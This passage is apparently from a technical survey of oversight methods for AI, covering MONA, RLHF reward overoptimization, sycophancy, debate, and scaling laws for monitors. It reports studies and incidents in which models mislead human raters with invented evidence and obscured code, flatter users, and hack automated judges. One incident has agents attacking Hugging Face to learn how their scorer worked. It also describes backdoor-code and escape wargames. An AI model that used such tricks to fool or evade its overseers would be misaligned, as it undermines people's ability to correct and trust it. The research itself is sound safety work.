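The first is very restrictive, since she has to be able to complete the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues used the second in their main experiments with language models, and they expect it to be the right choice in many cases because people can often recognise a useful step in a plan they couldn't have carried out. The last is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

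With the third option, a more capable evaluator can make things worse. If the engineer asks a prediction market how an agent's loan summaries will perform, a trader may notice the hidden signal and bet that the agent will score well, without telling anyone why. The engineer would then see a high forecast and approve.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the fourth option in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result served as the approval for the summary. MONA agents trained this way again learned to reveal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to tone as any reader might, with no prearranged code. An overseer who finishes the task can therefore complete a hack without knowing it, and her approval rewards the agent for steering her.

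Filan said the general danger arises when the overseer has a middle level of understanding. Suppose an agent proposes to set up a company. If the overseer doesn't foresee that it will make a lot of money, she gives the proposal no special credit. If she foresees both the money and the fraud that will produce it, she rejects the proposal. But if she foresees only the money, she approves, and MONA trains the agent to start companies of this kind. Lindner agreed that this could happen, particularly with prediction markets, but he found it hard to imagine someone predicting the outcome well without seeing how it would come about. Filan replied that people do this whenever they hand a goal to someone else. They can be confident that a competent manager will reach a profit target even if they don't know what the manager will do.

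This requirement for an evaluator differs from robustness in the usual sense. Better foresight helps only if she gets better at understanding how a plan works as well as at predicting how well it will score.

Judging a step isn't completely separate from judging its results. In the comments on the blog post, a reader worried that agents would learn actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. One of the authors replied with the example of an agent that clicks on the menu by mistake while booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer may approve the click, but she can see the agent's past actions and should approve of going back. The author would also let her see the immediate result of each click, since that seemed safe and would prevent many silly errors.

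### What step-by-step approval costs

MONA loses some good plans along with the bad ones, because the overseer can't approve of a step whose value she doesn't see. How much is lost depends on how far an agent can surpass an overseer who only rates it. Farquhar and colleagues prove a result for an idealised case in which the approval is the total reward the overseer could expect to collect if she took over after the step. The agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. Her preferred action is among its options, so if it chooses this way at every step, its expected total reward is at least as high as hers, whereas an agent that only imitated her would just match her.

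The agent's advantage comes from choosing each step better than the overseer would, but it still relies on her estimate of what follows. Her foresight therefore limits the agent, much as Hugh's judgment limits Arthur. The proof also measures success by the reward, which the designers don't trust.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake. The researchers think it would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because its value surprised people. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, wasn't convinced. He recalled that Lee Sedol thought hard about the move and that the commentators found it unusual but could follow the idea. A top professional might have rated it quite well, even if a strong amateur rated it poorly. Other moves that programs have discovered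 make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts around 200.

Filan suggested an experiment to test these impressions. Researchers could train a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program that plays like a good amateur, and see how much stronger the new program becomes. Lindner liked the idea and thought MONA might well reach a significantly superhuman level at Go if the approval were good. He doesn't claim it would match ordinary training when the reward is reliable, as it is in Go. He hopes for systems good enough to do valuable work, such as alignment research, with much less risk.

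He is optimistic because a person can recognize a good idea without being able to come up with it. He often reads a student's research proposal and sees that it is excellent, although he wouldn't have thought of it. An agent trained on his approval might therefore become a much better researcher than he is. Turner's objection to this hope still applies, since a whole proposal might be a single step.

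MONA also needs someone to supply the forecasts, which Lindner expects to be expensive. In some experiments, MONA partly makes up for this by learning from fewer attempts, since an agent that gets its first step right more often also explores better second steps. In the loan experiment, nothing rewarded the MONA agent for including useful facts in its summary. It succeeded because the applications were short enough for it to repeat nearly everything. With a long application and a strict limit on the summary's length, Lindner would expect worse decisions unless the overseer also rated how informative the summary was.

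A commenter on the blog post asked why anyone would train an agent this way if the overseer is an AI that could choose the actions itself. An author replied that the agent and the overseer in the loan task began as the same model, so the agent's score before training shows roughly what the overseer could have done alone, and MONA improved on that score. The reply is fair, but training for the second step also used the correct loan decisions, so the overseer's approval wasn't the only source of the improvement. The comparison doesn't work for the coding task, because only the agent had instructions to program badly.

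MONA's creators didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025. One of them wrote in the same discussion that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so developers who used MONA would probably lose more than they gained. In the paper, Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to try better monitoring first, and to consider MONA when they can't tolerate even rare failures that escape the monitor. They imagine an agent that learns to earn money by sending malicious emails. If developers train it against a scanner, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

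### Replacing the ideal overseer

The approval in the grid world came from a policy that already encoded the right behaviour, and no real overseer has such a policy. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced this with learned approval. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to a hack. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

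| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (DeepMind's data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval (DeepMind's data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack anything. Heath acknowledges this and notes that he trained for 1,536 steps, while the original researchers used about a million. Most of his results also come from single runs. More training might have made the agent competent or brought the hacking back.

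Heath's overseer also had an advantage that MONA is supposed to do without, because one of its classifiers had been trained on examples of hacking. A harder test would use an overseer that has never seen the hack and makes consistent mistakes about which moves are useful. Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see experiments on realistic tasks, in which developers try to build the best agent they can and compare kinds of approval along the way. His team had found such experiments too difficult when it began, because language models were still poor at learning over many steps.

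## Models trained on the approval of unaided people

Most chat assistants already learn from people's approval of individual answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and an algorithm trains the model to write answers that would get good ratings. RLHF is the closest thing to approval-direction in wide use, but the rater usually works quickly and alone, without any of the help that Christiano wanted the overseer to have.

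### One answer, one rating

RLHF usually has three stages:

1. People rate answers, or say which of two answers they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments.
3. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely.

As in Christiano's 2014 design, people judge the agent's actions rather than their outcomes, and a learned model of their approval replaces them once training is under way. But Hugh, the overseer in that design, was supposed to think for hours about each action, while a rater may spend a few minutes. The rater has also read the answer before rating it, so a persuasive answer can influence the rating.

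The two designs differ most in how the agent chooses. Arthur compares predicted ratings, whereas an RLHF model just writes an answer and may not have learned the goal of getting a high rating. Developers can get closer to Arthur's design with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. The whole system then chooses by predicted approval, whatever goals the language model has learned.

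A bad answer can get a high score for two reasons. The reward model may mispredict how people would judge the answer, or it may correctly predict a judgment that they would withdraw after more thought. Developers can often catch the first error by reading a few answers. The second is harder to catch because the answer may fool the developers too.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a reward model can depart from the judgments it is trained to imitate. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the results, and then optimized a language model against each of them.

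At first, the gold model's scores rose along with the smaller model's. With more optimization, the gold scores fell while the smaller model's scores went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold score R, measured from its starting value. They used d for the distance that optimization had moved the language model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). The curves are

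R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel them. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve gives the expected quality for any number of answers. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25 (numbers chosen only to show the shape), the results are:

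| Answers compared per question | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

All of the gain would disappear at about 24 million answers. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors would make high scores too optimistic but wouldn't lower true quality, so Gao and colleagues conclude from the fall that the errors must be distributed differently or that something other than noise is involved. The milder forms of the optimizer's curse therefore don't describe learned evaluators well, at least in this setup.

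Gold scores were higher when the evaluator, a reward model, was larger or trained on more data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A penalty for moving away from the original language model, a common precaution, worked like stopping the training early. It didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

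When the researchers compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between predicted and gold scores was almost the same. This seems to contradict the idea that more capable agents need more robust evaluators, but the larger model was only about five times the size of the smaller one. The training also found the reward model's errors by selection, and nothing suggests that either language model was working out how its evaluator could be fooled, so the result is little evidence about agents that can work this out.

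Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the shape is better established than the exact formula. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

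*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats Gao and colleagues' experiments as the closest precedent for its own work, but notes that they found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Developers therefore can't use the curves to calculate how many ratings would make an evaluator safe for a given amount of optimization.

### Wrong answers that people accept

In those experiments, one model stood in for people and another for their judgments, so no person was fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The language models in that study had about 7 billion parameters and are far behind current ones.

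In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

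Wen and colleagues trained one reading model against a reward model that imitated people's judgments on this task, and another against a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In a pilot study for programming, raters had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched individual raters' judgments almost as well as the raters' judgments matched each other.

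| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved. In the first row, raters did worse than chance by the end. They didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it.

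The reading models had invented evidence even before RLHF, but afterwards the evidence they invented was more convincing and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. In one case, a program passed all the raters' tests but failed nearly three quarters of the official ones. This resembles the bridge agent's appendix trick, because training had favoured programs with faults where raters didn't look.

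As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead of predicted approval. Accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled raters much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the setup. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the language model, and in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, without any of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, the language model answered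 with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then used a newer language model, asked it to reason step by step, and gave the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline depended on more than the missing text.

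Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues, who had criticized the experiment, that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often lack information too. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper didn't mention this, and that developers would normally regard such cuts as bugs. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

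Part of the result holds despite the criticism. The raters had the passage, unlike the reward model, and still accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. So a model that learned to persuade an evaluator with no access to the facts also persuaded hurried people who did have access. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people, and they retrained only one of the three models. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain the model to measure the effect.

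Their rerun also suggests that ordinary training can succeed without a robust evaluator. Nobody had secured the general reward model against deliberate attack, but once it had access to the story, optimizing for its approval made the answers more accurate. Approval-directed agents need informed oversight for the same reason.

### Flattery as exploited approval

A model can exploit a rater just by agreeing with her, without elaborate false arguments. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. A flattering answer that the rater overrates is an adversarial input even if the model didn't intend to deceive anyone.

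On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

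OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements separating the effects of the changes.

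The checks before release didn't stop the update. The results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal. If people like being flattered, they will tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up and prefer the model that writes them. Asking more users wouldn't have helped much, just as adding copies of an agent doesn't help much when they all make the same mistake. The expert testers were more useful because they judged something other than whether they enjoyed the conversation.

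OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should penalise flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them, which is Demski's hard problem of wireheading.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes flattery more common. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by exp(t × r), where r is the answer's score and t is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers all score 1 point more than answers that correct the user. With t = 1, the new rate of agreement is

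0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 40%,

and with t = 2 it is about 65%. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7% with t = 2. Training therefore has much less effect on a model that is already confident of the facts.

In general, scores vary within each group, and agreement becomes more common if the average of exp(t × r) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When t is small, the group with the higher average score nearly always becomes more common. When t is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if correcting answers score better on average. Under strong optimization, an evaluator's rare, large mistakes therefore matter more than its typical ones.

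Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. With best-of-n sampling, comparing more answers made the system agree more often on those prompts and correct the user more often on the others.

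These reward models favoured the truth on most prompts, and more optimization helped there, but on a large minority more optimization made things worse. The figures count the prompts on which agreement scored higher, not how often a model would agree, and companies train their leading models with private reward signals, so the figures don't show how often current assistants flatter people.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because people tend to reward answers that repeat their own mistakes. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts when they give a thumbs-up. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture, but the researchers haven't tested it.

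Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop training from making agreement more common. It needs a detector that can recognise both stated and implied agreement. They warn that a model trained against such a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes, as the block-moving agent did with Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector.

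### Agents that studied how they were scored

Flattery can arise without any interest in the evaluator, but some recent agents have shown one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation the following month. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing the answers. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, but agents still wanted passing scores on them. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, although, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't included such a check. Greenblatt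 (2026) adds in a separate summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

This is evidence that capable agents will sometimes direct their efforts at an evaluator, and may do so based on false beliefs about it. It supports Turner's concern about errors that agents seek out. But the evaluator was an automatic scorer, so the incident doesn't show how the same agents would treat a person whose approval they needed. It also doesn't establish that they were grader-optimizers, because an agent that wants to complete its assigned task, or that has learned in training to persist until it passes, could reason about the scorer in much the same way.

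Earlier evidence has a similar limit. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that models cheated on its evaluations while aware that users wouldn't want them to. The models therefore didn't cheat out of ignorance of users' wishes, but they could have had motives other than a desire for high scores. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants companies to investigate which motives lie behind the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

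## Measuring whether an overseer can keep up with the agent

Models can learn to mislead people who rate them without help, so it matters whether help would keep an overseer ahead of the agent. This is hard to test with an agent that surpasses every available expert, because nobody would know when the overseer was wrong. Researchers therefore have a weaker model or a non-expert oversee a stronger model on tasks whose answers the researchers already know. They can count the overseer's mistakes with and without help.

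### Four games between an overseer and an agent

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT, treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and Houdini, which is the agent trying to get past it. Language models played both parts in four games:

- *Mafia*: five villagers (Guards) try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them (Houdini), and vote that player out.
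- *Debate*: two models (Houdinis) argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) picks an answer.
- *Backdoor Code*: Houdini adds a fault to a working program that only one particular input sets off, and the Guard has to notice it.
- *Wargames*: Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates five simulated months.

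From the results, the researchers gave each model two ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. One measured its skill as a Guard and the other its skill as Houdini. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. The researchers then plotted both ratings against each model's score on Chatbot Arena, which they used as a rough measure of general ability.

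More capable models were better judges in Debate and better monitors in Wargames, but they were hardly any better as Houdini in either game. In Mafia they improved in both roles, and faster as villagers. In Backdoor Code, Houdini's skill rose steeply while the Guard's hardly rose at all, mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

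### How many steps of oversight are best

A Guard too weak to oversee an agent might still oversee a system halfway between them in capability, which could then serve as the next Guard. This is the idea behind amplification, and Engels and colleagues calculated when it helps. Adding a step makes each one easier, but it also adds a chance of failure because every step has to succeed.

Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final agent, and let D be the number of points by which the final agent's rating as Houdini exceeds the first Guard's rating as a Guard. If n equal steps cover the gap, the agent's lead at each step is D − G + G/n, and the chance that all of them succeed is

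p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n).

In one of the paper's cases, G is 500 and D is 300. With one step, the agent leads by 300 points and the Guard wins 15% of the time. With two steps, the agent leads by only 50 points in each, so the Guard has a 43% chance of winning each step and an 18% chance of winning both. With three steps, the Guard leads by 33 points in each, but its chance of winning all three is 16%. Two steps are therefore best, though oversight still fails about 82% of the time.

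The result depends heavily on G − D, which is the Guard's advantage over an agent of equal general ability. The formula gives the following chances if the final agent is always 300 points ahead of the first Guard:

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% | 16% | 11% |
| 600 points | 15% | 49% | 61% | 65% |

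A chain of overseers is useful only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight when both sides are equally capable. Christiano's inductive argument for amplification also depends on this advantage, because small steps help only if the overseer tends to prevail at each one.

Engels and colleagues also applied their method to the skill levels they had measured. For an agent 400 points more capable than the first Guard, and with the best number of steps, they estimate that oversight succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is close to chance, since a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

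These percentages are rough. The models differed by at most 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The models also deceived the Guard because they were instructed to. And the calculation treats the steps as independent, although a Guard that wrongly trusts one system may pass the mistake on to every later step.

### Debate as a form of help

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way of supervising AI. An overseer who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when an equally capable opponent points it out. If the engineer let a second agent argue against each bridge-maintenance plan, and rewarded it whenever she rejected one, that agent would have a strong incentive to search the whole plan for flaws, including the appendix.

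*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with having the judge answer alone and with *consultancy*, in which a single model argued for an answer while the judge asked it questions. The study used nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing and mostly weaker models judging. All of these models are now well behind the best.

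Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, most judges did better with debate than alone, though judges who read the article themselves did better still. When everyone had the same information, debate helped only a little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better alone.

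Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is close to an agent presenting its own plan for approval. The judge was just as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps in some cases and not in others. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, debate raised the judge's score, which combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions, by 7 to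 16 points over consultancy. In the other two, it made no difference. When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, the mistake an agent seeking approval would exploit.

Debate worked in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the failed pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts researchers reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those with one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

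This bears on the hope that checking a plan is easier than thinking of one. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, yet two pairings gained nothing from debate. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the important difference is between how well the critic can check solutions and how well the judge can, but they caution that five pairings are only enough to suggest such a rule.

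Help of this kind seems to work for people too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half of the judges started with a false belief. They chose between two statements, read material written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from a single consultant. The groups started from different levels, so the comparison is less clean, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

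Among AI judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. No method of combining several AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. Amplification relies on AI systems for much of the oversight, so its prospects look worse than the human results suggest.

The format may also need to suit the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models resolve their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judge but made them about 3–4% worse for two stronger ones. Checking a shared conclusion was apparently easier for the weakest judge than choosing between two sophisticated opponents.

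### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate assumes that the honest side can find the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a case in which it can't, called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with one false step, and neither side can work out which step it is. Even if the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, the argument looks sound to the judge.

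The judge can't rely on checking every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument an AI can follow in a few steps may be too long for anyone to write out in steps a person can check. Debaters therefore break a question into smaller ones, and the judge follows only one branch, usually the one the opponent attacks.

In a standard example, N has several hundred digits and is the product of two large primes, but a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A number that isn't prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root, so the dishonest debater splits that interval into a thousand ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor of N. This claim is false for only one range. The honest debater can quickly calculate that N isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the divisor, and finding it may take any computer too long. If the rules let the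 honest debater dispute only one range, it has a one in a thousand chance of picking the range that contains the divisor.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The *prover* breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives the probability that each claim is true, without having to say which one is false.
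3. The prover picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question that the judge can answer.

In the example, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't easily show that any of these probabilities is wrong, because it doesn't know where the divisor is either. But a thousand claims that are each 99.9% likely include one false claim on average, so they don't establish that N is prime. The prover therefore no longer gains anything from a flaw that neither side can find.

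An honest prover needs a *stable* argument to win, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. An argument that a bridge is safe because each of its thousand bolts is sound isn't stable, since slight doubt about every bolt adds up to serious doubt about the bridge. An argument that the bridge would stand even with fifty bolts missing is much more stable. The prover may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims. An overseer who relied on this method would then reject some good plans, which is safer than approving bad ones but limits what the agent can do.

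The judge also has to answer the last question correctly. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and others, which finds that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. An agent could therefore exploit a judge's predictable mistakes about small questions, even in a well-designed debate.

### Judges under pressure from training

Most of the models in these experiments were prompted to argue and had not been trained to persuade that particular judge. Training is a harder test because it repeatedly rewards whatever the judge accepts.

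Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve difficult mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts as its reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI replaces human raters.) In the ordinary version, the weaker model, acting as judge, read a solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique. The researchers trained one model as both solver and critic, and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution.

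Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. With a critic, its verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy from falling after the peak, which matters because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Part of this stability may have come from slower learning, since the debate version had a quarter of the learning rate and used half of each batch to train the critic. Slower learning alone wouldn't explain the higher peak, though.

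In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think that training on debate will probably lead to similar tricks unless developers restrict the players. They also describe work by Wells and others in which solvers improved while critics learned to win with spurious objections. An assistant that helps the overseer can also exploit her if it is rewarded for getting her to agree.

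It is tempting to assume that an overseer is safe as long as it is more capable than the agent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested something close to this with small models. He trained them on school mathematics problems, with a second model's opinion of each solution as the reward. The judges had no critic and didn't see the correct answers. These are some of the results for an agent with half a billion parameters that began with 33% of its answers right:

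| Judge | Size relative to the agent | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Agent's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 times | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 15 times | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16 times | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15 times | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Every judge in the table was larger than the agent, yet each came to accept many more wrong answers as training selected for errors that the judge missed. Some of these errors were simple. One solution correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it.

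Wang also asked whether the judge's lead over the agent or the judge's own accuracy determines how badly training fools the judge. More accurate judges generally ended up less deceived. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But with only twelve combinations of judge and agent, he couldn't separate the two explanations statistically. If the judge's own accuracy matters more, keeping the overseer ahead of the agent won't be enough, because the overseer also has to be good at the task.

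### Why strength is not robustness

The clearest evidence that a capable system can still be easy to exploit comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that won 97% of its games against the superhuman program KataGo, and more than 99% when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs.

A single scale of ability can't describe these results. The adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time, so the Elo formula would rate it about 600 points higher. KataGo ranks far above every human, yet amateurs can beat the adversary. The calculation of oversight steps uses the same formula, so it leaves out the possibility that an agent learns one trick that works on its particular overseer.

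According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI's 2023 analysis, the attack still worked when KataGo had more time to think and examined up to ten million positions before each move. The adversary also beat other strong Go programs that it had never trained against, and human experts could learn its strategy and use it.

KataGo's developers could at least try to repair it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They used a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the attack, trained another against a series of new adversaries, and built a program with a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original, in which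 the program overlooks a threat to a ring of its own stones.

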